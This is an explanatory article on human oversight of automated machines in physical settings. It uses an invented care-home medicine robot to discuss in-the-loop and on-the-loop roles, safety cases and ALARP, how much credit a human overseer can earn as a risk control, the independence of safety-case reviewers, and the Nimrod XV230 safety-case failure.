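# Human oversight of automated systems in physical settings: who checks the safety case and who is accountable when they fail

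## What do oversight, safety case and accountability mean for machines that act in the physical world?

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by at least one person with the authority to influence what it does. A nurse who confirms a dose before a pump delivers it exercises oversight, and so does a technician who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a screen. In physical settings the system moves, lifts, heats, locks or doses, so its errors can injure people directly. Before a machine enters use, its makers and users often write a safety case, which is an argument that the machine is safe. That argument may rely on a person to catch the machine's errors. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened after an injury and to face the consequences.

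### An invented example: the medicine robot

In an invented care home with sixty residents on three floors, a wheeled robot carries medicines every morning and evening from a locked room on the ground floor to the floors above. It sends a request to the lift's controller and rides up alone. It passes fire doors that magnets hold open until the alarm sounds. The medicines travel in a locked drawer that only staff can open. When the robot cannot find a way forward, perhaps because a linen trolley blocks the corridor, it stops and signals a support centre in another city. An employee there looks through its cameras and tells it to wait, turn back or go ahead slowly. This is called remote assistance, which means that a person elsewhere gives information or decisions to a machine that otherwise acts by itself.

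Six parties have a hand in the robot's safety. None of them holds all the controls or all the knowledge.

| Party | Controls | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, which makes and sells the robot (the EU's AI Act says "provider") | Sensors, brakes, software and its updates | Test results, faults at other sites | How this home runs at night |
| Integrator, which fits the robot to the building | Links to lift and fire alarm, the robot's map, speed limits | How the whole system behaved at handover | What has changed since |
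| Building owner | Lift, fire doors, alarm, network | Fire plan, maintenance history | How the robot's software reacts to a fault in the lift |
| Care provider, the deployer (the organisation that uses the machine) | Routes, hours, staffing, training | Residents' needs, near misses that staff report | How the robot detects people |
| Remote-support firm | Its helpers' workload and instructions, the order to proceed | What the cameras show, how often the robot gets stuck | What lies outside the picture |
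| Care worker on shift | Stop button, medicine drawer | Which resident is unsteady tonight | Why the robot has stopped, or what it will do next |

The care worker and the remote helper are the overseers, the people whose job is to approve, supervise, assist or stop the machine. The helper can release the robot but cannot see round the corner, and the care worker, who could, may be washing someone in a bedroom with the door shut.

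### What happens if the human does nothing?

Writers on automation use "human in the loop" loosely, partly because the phrase comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose dropping the spatial metaphor and looking at cause and effect. Their distinction between constitutive and corrective roles can be applied in practice by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

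A person is in the loop if the action does not happen without them. A person is on the loop if the action goes ahead without them, but they were watching and could have stopped or changed it in time. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the action goes ahead and nobody could have intervened before it took effect, the operation is fully automatic.

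The medicine robot fits all of these descriptions, each for a different action. The drawer stays shut until the care worker presents a badge and confirms the resident's name, so a human is in the loop. The robot drives along the corridor unless somebody presses the stop button, so a care worker walking beside it is on the loop. When its laser scanner detects an ankle just ahead, the robot brakes faster than any person could react, so the braking is fully automatic. Baum and Laux describe a similar mixture in a car. The driver must confirm lane changes and can override the choice of route, but cannot intervene in emergency braking while it happens. A buyer who reads "a human in the loop" in a brochure therefore still needs to know which action it refers to.

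The test also settles some borderline cases. On the scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer that acts if the human approves is one level below a computer that acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind. If the remote helper is distracted, a robot that needs them to press "proceed" stays where it is, while a robot that gives them ten seconds to object moves forward.

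Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, instead draw the line by how far the person's input can alter the result. They call it "trivial monitoring" when the person can only let the process run or halt it. A driver who can only accept or reject a single proposed route fits this label, whereas Baum and Laux would place the driver in the loop if the car cannot set off without acceptance. Chiodo and colleagues' measure exposes a real limit, since a helper who can only choose "go" or "wait" on a screen cannot correct a bad route. But "trivial" is a poor word for monitoring moving machines, because halting a robot before it hits someone may be the most valuable thing a person can do. Chiodo and colleagues grant that the power to halt is a crucial safety role.

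Baum and Laux also apply "on the loop" to people who review logs afterwards or set limits in advance. For physical machines the narrower usage is safer, because lowering a speed limit afterwards does not help a resident the robot has already struck. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review overall performance. It recommends layering these arrangements according to the stakes, with in-the-loop approval where vulnerable people are concerned.

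However, approval takes time and attention, a trade-off that aviation faced early. Pilots distinguish management by consent, in which the automation waits for explicit agreement, from management by exception, in which it can start an action on its own. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, mainly for reasons of control. Under high workload or time pressure, the preference shifted towards exception. These stated preferences do not show which arrangement is safer, though 78.2% of the pilots had at some point been surprised by their automation. Industry may shift the same way. Interviewees for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop supervision as confidence grows.

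Having a person in the causal chain does not guarantee good oversight. Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if that person is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their distinction and concludes that a gate people pass through as a matter of routine provides no oversight. A care worker who unlocks the drawer with a badge without reading the label is in the loop but checks nothing. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, argues that regulators should regulate the human and the machine as one system instead of carelessly adding a person to it.

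### What physical settings change

A robot's mistake is harder to undo than a chatbot's wrong answer, which a user can often disregard. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, points out that physical dynamics can amplify an error in perception or planning before anyone corrects it. Physical actions are also typically irreversible, it adds, so a machine needs a way to recover from failures as well as protection against them. Screening the machine's instructions for dangerous language doesn't help much, because a harmless-sounding instruction can produce a hazardous movement in the wrong surroundings. For example, "Take the tablets to room 12" contains no dangerous language, but a robot following it could injure someone lying on the floor outside the room.

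The time for intervention is short. An alert person beside the medicine robot might need a second and a half to notice trouble and press the stop button. At a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second, the robot covers nearly two metres in that time. A care worker at the far end of the corridor could not stop it in time. So whenever its overseer walks away, the robot goes from on-the-loop supervision to fully automatic operation, even though the written procedure has not changed.

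Many of the people at risk never agreed to the robot's use. When a care provider chooses a robot, a visiting grandchild has no say in the decision, and a resident with dementia may not understand what the robot is. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, note that such systems already work in elder-care homes, and they list mistakenly injuring an innocent passer-by among the immediate and irreversible harms a physical machine can cause.

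Stopping a robot, the usual remedy, can be dangerous. A robot that stops in a fire doorway keeps the door from closing, and one that stops in a lift delays paramedics. Wherever it stops, a resident may miss a time-critical dose of medication while it waits. Human-in-the-loop control is therefore safe by default only where inaction is harmless, because the robot stays put if the remote helper does not answer.

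### Safety case, hazard and risk control

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives almost the same definition. The practice grew out of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety and Environmental Cases/Assessments* (2022), calls for evidence that the operating context has been described accurately, hazards have been identified, and controls have been applied until the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It also calls for a yearly review, and a new report after an accident, a modification or a change of use. The guidance does not bind care homes,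 but it shows why the stated environment matters. If a safety case assumes quiet corridors, it no longer holds once the owner turns the lounge into bedrooms. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes two uses for a safety case. Before an accident it sets out who must reduce which risk, and afterwards lawyers can use it to trace where risk reduction failed.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a robot moving while a person is in its path. This follows the handbook for STPA, a method of hazard analysis. As the Eclipse Foundation quotes it, the handbook defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the surroundings. Machinery engineers use the word more broadly. IEC's *hazard*, an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines it as a "potential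 source of harm", and Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) cites the same phrase from ISO 12100, the international standard for safe machine design. By the broader definition, the robot's heavy body is a hazard even in an empty storeroom. The narrower definition is more useful for discussing oversight, because an overseer can notice a state and end it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

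A risk control is anything that people rely on to prevent a hazard or limit its harm. The measures in ISO 12100 include inherently safe design, guards and other protective devices, and information for the user, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO 12100:2010*. For the medicine robot, these might be a low top speed, a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, and a page in the staff handbook. Ryan and colleagues add operational controls and give manual intervention as an example, so a person can be a risk control in the same sense as the bumper. Unlike the bumper, a person has other work to do, and how far a safety argument can rely on someone who is busy is a separate question.

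### Four senses of responsibility, and accountability

The word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a drunken sea captain, reprinted in Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and for the loss of the ship because his drinking led to it. A court held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to machines and attaches conditions to each sense.

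Suppose the medicine robot stops at a linen trolley one evening. The remote helper sees a gap and tells it to go ahead. A resident with a walking frame then steps out of a bedroom that is outside the helper's view. The trolley also blocks the scanner's view of her, and the robot knocks her down.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of the event, though not necessarily the main one. People, machines and objects can all be causes. Porter and colleagues count a factor as a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set", meaning that it belongs to a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome and would not have been enough without it. The helper's instruction passes this test. The trolley, the height at which the manufacturer mounted the scanner, and the speed that the integrator chose may pass it too.

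Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues hold that a fair assignment is clear, suits the context, is within the person's capabilities and the support they have, and does not conflict with their other duties. If the care provider's procedure requires staff to monitor the robot at all times, but one care worker has twenty residents to put to bed, the assignment fails the last two conditions even if nothing goes wrong. A duty can also be left unassigned. The integrator may assume that the care provider keeps the corridor clear of trolleys, while the care provider assumes that the robot can handle them.

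A person is morally responsible for a result only if they caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and were in a position to foresee it. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. A helper who could not have known that the picture cut off a doorway may have caused the fall without deserving blame for it.

Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. In the common-law tort of negligence, the injured resident must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury falls within the scope of the duty. Other rules don't require the defendant to be at fault, so the party that pays may not be the one to blame. As Johnson notes, a company can be strictly liable even if it did everything possible to make its product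 safe, and under vicarious liability an employer is liable for an employee's wrong.

A robot can be responsible only in the sense that it caused an outcome or was assigned a task. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it is not morally responsible because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Some writers infer that nobody is responsible for certain harms, a possibility known as the responsibility gap.

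Someone can be accountable even when nobody was at fault. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's article on European government, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an inspectorate or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because it does not by itself bring scrutiny by a particular forum. If the manufacturer posts the robot's logs online, the resident's family can read them, but nobody gains the right to demand an explanation. The care worker's forum is her manager, who can call her in the next morning to explain the trolley even if she was blameless and owes nothing. But the engineer who chose the scanner's height may never have to answer a question about it unless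 a court or a regulator opens a case.

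## How does a safety case show that a machine is safe enough, and how much can it count on a human?

The person who chose the height of the medicine robot's scanner has to justify that choice in a safety case before the robot enters use.

### Building the argument

The writers first describe what the machine will do and where, and all the later steps depend on this description. For the medicine robot, they describe the two daily rounds, the lift, the width and lighting of the corridors, and the people in them, some of whom walk with frames or sit down on the floor.

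Engineers then search for hazards, often using guide words to consider how each step could go wrong. SHARD, a method for computer-based systems, has five: omission, commission, early, late and value. For example, the remote helper's order to proceed might never arrive, leaving the robot blocking a corridor (omission), or the robot might move without it (commission). The helper might send the order before a resident has finished passing (early). The order might reach the robot after the scene has changed (late), or direct it the wrong way (value).

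In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues analysed MammoBot, a two-armed research robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, when radiation keeps staff away. They combined SHARD's guide words with STPA, which can find unsafe commands even where every component works. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state. The team therefore added requirements that make safety depend less on a person's timing. MammoBot moves only after the patient's posture and the system's readiness have been checked and the radiographer has approved. The patient and the radiographer can each halt it, and a separate hardware stop disables the motors.

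Each hazard then leads to a testable claim, such as "The robot stops at least 30 centimetres short of a standing person", which an engineer can check with a tape measure. "The robot is safe around residents" would be too vague to test. The writers attach evidence to each claim, such as brake tests or fault records from other sites, and list the assumptions they have not proved. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) works through an example for a hypothetical robot in a storage pond for nuclear material. It offers two alternative ways to control the collision hazard and leaves marked placeholders where a real robot's documents would go. It also studies the design options and gives reasons for the choices, which a reader needs to judge whether a safer design was available.

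Many industries draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how the writers split it into smaller goals. They keep splitting until a piece of evidence, called a solution, can directly support each goal. Context, assumptions and justifications are attached at the side. For the robot, the goal "no resident suffers injury in a collision" might split into one goal for people the scanner detects and another for people it misses. The brake-test report would support the first. A small symbol marks any goal that still lacks support.

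Writers can also reuse an argument pattern, which is a diagram with blanks for a particular system's details. This saves work, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. The notation makes a missing link easy to see. It is less helpful for spotting weak evidence, because a brake test on dry concrete looks the same in the diagram as one on the home's wet vinyl floor.

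### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

No set of controls removes all risk, so the last step is to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. British health and safety law requires the people in charge to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A safety measure is reasonably practicable unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The people in charge therefore can't leave a measure out merely because its burden outweighs its benefit. Neither courts nor regulators have fixed how large the disproportion must be.

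Suppose that halving the robot's speed past bedroom doors adds ten minutes to each round. The care provider has to compare those ten minutes with the injuries that the lower speed would prevent. It cannot reject the change just because collisions are already rare. A robot with a good safety record can fail the ALARP test because its maker left off a cheap bumper. Some risks are too high for any benefit to justify, however difficult or expensive they are to reduce.

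Another common test compares the machine with a human. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls "safer than human" just a starting point, because the answer depends on which driver, when and where. The same problem arises with the medicine robot. A care worker pushing a trolley might bump into more people than the robot does, but would probably notice a resident on the floor. The robot could therefore cause fewer collisions overall and still put the residents who fall most often at higher risk. Koopman argues that no single number defines "safe enough" and that a developer must also address ethical concerns, uncertainty and safety over the product's whole life.

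### What machine learning adds

Developers of conventional software can write down what a program should do, and a reviewer can check the program against that specification. Developers of a person detector collect labelled images that partly replace the written specification, because nobody can completely describe how people look to a camera.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) builds the safety argument in six stages while the machine-learning component is being developed. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a driverless car's stop-sign detector. They first define the scope, then derive the detector's requirements from hazards identified for the whole car. The detector must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.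 False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, because needless braking could cause a rear-end collision.

Engineers then translate these duties into measures that suit a learned model. Here they require the model to score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a combined measure of how well it finds and locates objects. It must reach that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when the sign is partly hidden.

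The third stage concerns the data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that do not apply there. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because it has too few real ones. In the fourth stage, training, the developers log their choices, including how they balanced missed signs against false detections. Verification then tests the software on difficult images that the developers have not used. An illustrative test adds artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90, and the safety case must then show that the car will not meet thicker fog in normal use. Finally, engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer, where a lighter version of the software may perform worse.

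For the medicine robot, completeness would require images of people in wheelchairs, behind walking frames and lying on the floor at night. A detector trained on images of upright warehouse workers could score well overall and still miss the residents who most need it to detect them.

The figure of 95% per frame is also not enough to work out how often the car will miss a sign completely, because misses in successive frames are probably related. A branch that covers the sign in one frame probably covers it in the next nine. Several frames give the car several chances to see the sign, but ten misses in a row would be almost impossible only if the misses were independent.

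AMLAS reapplies its deployment stage to every update and calls for two kinds of monitoring in use. Online monitoring checks the model's performance while it runs, so that the system can switch to a safer mode. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements still suit the workplace. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis that could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard, and the team had to reopen its hazard analysis after it emerged in clinical use. A care home would have the same reason to reopen its analysis if staff found that the robot stops for residents but not for their guide dogs.

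AMLAS covers only a learned component, so the safety case for the whole robot needs other guidance. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to set precise safety metrics, how to justify the data and how to keep the evidence valid over a system's life. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises the method for its focus on development and its reliance on manual work. AMLAS was also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, extend it to software that learns by trial and error, and replace the fixed data sets with plans for training, testing and verification. Their simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The wording of their collision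 requirement leaves unclear whether 0.1 is the highest probability they allow, so the requirement can't be tested as written, even though it includes a number.

UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole. Its third edition, published in March 2023, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard contains lists of prompts, which are topics for the writers of a safety case to consider. According to the scope text in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the standard's requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add items of their own. Working through every prompt therefore does not by itself show that a product is safe. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*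 (2026) combines the standard with a newer one for automated driving, on the ground that older car standards do not go far enough for highly automated vehicles.

UL 4600 applies to products that operate without human supervision. If the safety case for the medicine robot depends on a care worker watching it, the writers must find support for that part elsewhere.

### Counting a person as a risk control

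When a safety case credits a person with catching the machine's errors, the calculation looks like this:

harms per year = dangerous encounters per year × chance that the machine misses × chance that the human also misses, given that the machine missed

A dangerous encounter is one that ends in harm unless the machine or the human acts. Suppose the machine has 100 of them a year and misses 1 in 100, which leaves one a year for the human to catch. If the human misses 1 in 10 of these, harm occurs once every ten years on average. If the human misses 6 in 10, it occurs six times every ten years.

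Both figures can describe the same person. In a test, a care worker might watch all 100 encounters and miss 10. The one encounter that the robot also missed hardly affects the total. The worker could miss that type of case 60% of the time and the others about 9.5% of the time, and still average 1 in 10. A safety case that used that average in the formula would understate the harm sixfold.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models doctors reading breast X-rays with a computer that highlights suspicious features. If the doctor and the computer look for those features separately, the chance that both miss them is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both, zero when their failures are independent, and negative when the cases that are hard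 for one are easy for the other.

Their numerical example uses invented but realistic values and covers the more general situation in which the computer's output influences the reader. All the patients in it have cancer. In ordinary screening, 90% of these cases are easy and 10% are difficult. The computer misses 7% of the easy cases and 41% of the difficult ones, or about 10% overall. When it misses a cancer, the reader also misses it in 18% of the easy cases and 90% of the difficult ones. The reader misses about 19% of all the cancers, but the figures imply a miss rate of about 46% for those the computer missed. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would suggest that both fail in 2% of cases, but the true figure is nearly 5%.

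The example also shows where improving the computer helps most. Cutting its misses on easy cases tenfold lowers the reader's overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, whereas the same cut on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. By the same reasoning, the maker of the medicine robot should concentrate on situations where care workers are least likely to help.

A robot and the people overseeing it can fail together for several reasons. A trolley can hide a resident from both the scanner and the care worker behind the robot. The remote helper looks through the robot's own cameras, so a dirty lens affects both the helper and the robot. If the robot sounds a warning only when it detects a person, a missed detection also means no warning. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, points out that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure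 probabilities of two barriers when the same cause can make both fail. It adds that even an independent barrier may fail too often or act too late.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that even a mediocre AI assistant can make work much safer if its errors correlate only weakly with its user's. In its example, a human finds 80% of hazards and an assistant finds 70%. If their errors are independent, 6% of hazards get past both. But the same success rates are compatible with any joint miss rate from 0% to 20%, and at 20% the assistant is no improvement on the human alone. A safety case can therefore count on the benefit only if somebody has measured how often the two miss the same hazards.

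The human's miss rate may also rise as the machine improves, because a supervisor who rarely sees a failure may stop expecting one. If the robot's misses fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 while the human's rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, the number of harms would not change. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore say that a safety case for supervised road tests must show that the supervisor is alert, responds in time and handles the failure adequately, and that the pattern of the machine's failures is one a human can supervise.

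### What the process industries allow

Chemical plants and fuel depots have long relied on operators to respond to alarms. In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), their engineers multiply how often something goes wrong by the chance that each layer of protection fails, then compare the result with a target. If a tank begins to overfill once in ten years, the operator fails to respond 1 time in 10 and an automatic cut-off fails 1 time in 100, the expected rate is one spill in 10,000 years. This calculation is valid only if the layers are independent.

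Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular checks on these arrangements, a rate of 1 in 100 may be achievable, and HSE accepts no claim of a lower rate. According to industry advice in its guidance, the operator needs a simple written procedure for responding to each safety-related alarm and training in it, the alarm must stay in view while it is active, and the company must state and verify the operator's workload.

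The international standard for automatic safety systems in these industries is IEC 61511, published in Britain as BS EN 61511. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims up to a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and the operator's response can treat them as a low-integrity function, though it must still manage the alarm more strictly than an ordinary one. If it claims a larger reduction, it must treat the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system under the standard. The guidance does not establish how reliable a particular operator is.

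In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016), an engineer at HSE's laboratory, explains that HSE credits an operator's response to an alarm only if the operator can detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. Companies often consider only the detection. HSE gives no credit if the alarm uses the same sensor as the ordinary control system, if the operator's response works through equipment that belongs to another layer of protection, or if the operator has other demands on their time. Chambers also found that companies made optimistic claims about human reliability, some of them without studying how operators did the job. Before the Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005, operators both controlled the filling of tanks and provided the protection against overfilling. Afterwards the industry added an electromechanical final layer of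 protection.

By HSE's standards, a care home robot's safety case would get no credit for a care worker preventing a collision with a resident the robot had failed to detect. The 1-in-10 figure is a convention for trained operators who respond to a clear alarm. A care worker in the corridor has other work, and no alarm sounds when the robot fails to detect someone.

### A safety argument for the medicine robot

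The top goal is that the robot is acceptably safe to carry medicines on two rounds a day in this home. The context is the home's present layout and residents, and a stated minimum number of staff. The strategy is to address collisions, blocked escape routes and medication errors in turn. In the last column, "nobody" means the claim does not depend on anyone acting correctly while the home uses the robot.

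| Claim or assumption | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. The robot stops short of anyone its scanner can see | Braking tests in these corridors with walking frames, wheelchairs and a dummy on the floor | Nobody |
| 1b. If it touches someone, a bumper cuts the motor, and it moves too slowly to knock them over | Force measurements, tests of the bumper's separate circuit | Nobody |
| 1c. After a blockage it moves on only if the way is clear | Helper's training, camera coverage of every doorway | Remote helper |
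| 2a. It never chooses to stop in a fire doorway or the lift | Site tests with the alarm and with lift faults | Nobody |
| 2b. If it breaks down there, someone moves it within two minutes | Timed drills on the evening shift | Care worker |
| 3a. Each resident receives the right medicine | Audits of names against labels | Care worker |
| 3b. If the robot fails, staff deliver the medicines by hand in time | Alarm tests, drills | Care worker |
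| Assumption: corridors stay free of trolleys during rounds | Spot checks | Care staff |
| Assumption: nobody alters the building without a fresh review | Change procedure | Building owner |

Six of the nine entries depend on a person, and claim 1c is the weakest of them because the helper's view is limited. The argument should therefore give the helper no credit for preventing collisions, and the helper's order should end the robot's wait without overriding its scanner. The earlier figures imply that the robot would then touch one resident a year. If one in twenty of these low-speed touches caused a fall with an injury, that would be 0.05 harms a year, half the figure that relied on an alert human.

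That estimate depends on claim 1b, which needs more evidence than force measurements because a frail resident can lose their balance from a light touch or from surprise. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists the robot causing a patient to lose their balance and fall among the hazards of an assistive robot. The bumper must also have its own way of cutting the power, since a single faulty relay could otherwise disable both the bumper's stop and the scanner's.

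Other duties must stay with people, but designers can make those people more likely to succeed. The same analysis recommends that the robot regularly send a "heartbeat" signal to the staff's control panel. For claim 3b, the panel could sound an alarm when the signal stops, so that staff notice a robot with a flat battery before a resident misses a dose. Claim 2b is harder to support because it requires a care worker who is free to leave a resident at once and strong enough to push the robot. If the drills show that two workers on the evening shift cannot manage it, the provider needs more staff, a lighter robot or a route that avoids the fire doors.

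## Who checks the safety case, and how independent are they?

The people who write a safety case usually want the machine to enter service, so someone who loses nothing by rejecting their argument should check it. The manager of the care home is a poor choice because she has no training in braking tests or relay circuits and may already have told the residents' families that the robot is coming. Five other kinds of checker are common.

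| Checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Can the checker stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own engineers, from outside the design team | The maker | Potentially everything, including failed tests | Only if management backs them |
| An independent assessor hired for the job | The maker or the buyer | What the client hands over and the contract allows | Only if a law or contract requires the assessor's signature |
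| An approved outside body (in EU law, a "notified body") | The maker, which also chooses it | Technical documents and often a sample machine | Yes, where the law requires its certificate |
| A regulator that must give permission | Taxpayers, or the industry through official fees | The safety case before operation starts, and the site | Yes |
| A regulator that may ask later | Usually taxpayers | What it requests, often after a complaint or an accident | Not in advance, but it may be able to order a recall |

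The checkers who know a machine best also tend to be the least independent of its maker. An in-house engineer can find a failed test that no report mentions, but answers to the directors who promised a delivery date. The clinical safety officers who review digital systems for the NHS are often in this position. Outside reviewers have to start from the documents. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review, notes that they may need to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument and its evidence. Safety case authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do.

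A maker that pays its assessor can decide how many days of checking to buy and whom to hire next time, even if the assessor is honest.

The two kinds of regulator also differ in what happens if they do nothing. A machine that needs a regulator's permission stays out of use if the regulator never reads the safety case, but it goes into use anyway if the regulator only has the power to ask for the case later. Offshore oil is an example of the stricter arrangement, which requires permission first. Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator, explains in *Review of "The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation"* that a company in British or Australian waters must produce a safety case. The company decides what to argue, and the regulator scrutinises it. England's Building Safety Regulator has a comparable power over new high-rise housing.

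### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, was on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into its loss, described the last minutes in a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of the end of mid-air refuelling, the crew received two warnings at almost the same time, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist. They carried out their drills and turned towards Kandahar. They could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

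RAF Nimrod XV230 was lost after fuel met a pipe at about 400 degrees. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official report, traced the danger through three design changes. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, dates a duct for hot engine air to about 1969, an air-conditioning unit fed by that duct to about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment to about 1989. The fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling and ran back along the aircraft to the duct.

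A safety case should have caught this. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun the year before. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

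The resulting safety case described the aircraft as safer than it was. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the errors. According to the safety case, the zone where the fire started had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither. The hot duct was supposedly in use only while the engines started, when crews used it throughout the flight. The safety case relied on insulation that had gaps. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although by 2006 the fleet was having about one leak a fortnight. Mechanics and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could have corrected much of this, but none of them had taken part and very few knew that the safety case existed.

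BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings the company gave the impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work, had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit it, and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that QinetiQ signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

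Three organisations checked the Nimrod's safety case, so on paper all three would have had to miss the same fire hazard. But their checks were not independent, because all three assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. A robot's scanner and its remote helper are not independent either if both depend on one dirty lens. The later signatures also added almost nothing to the first, since a reviewer who does not read a report can't discover what its author left out.

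The organisations also had little reason to slow down. The part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was under orders to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave blamed individuals as well as "organisational causes". The review names eight people across the three organisations as primarily responsible for the failures of the safety case, and criticises two senior officers who oversaw the cuts.

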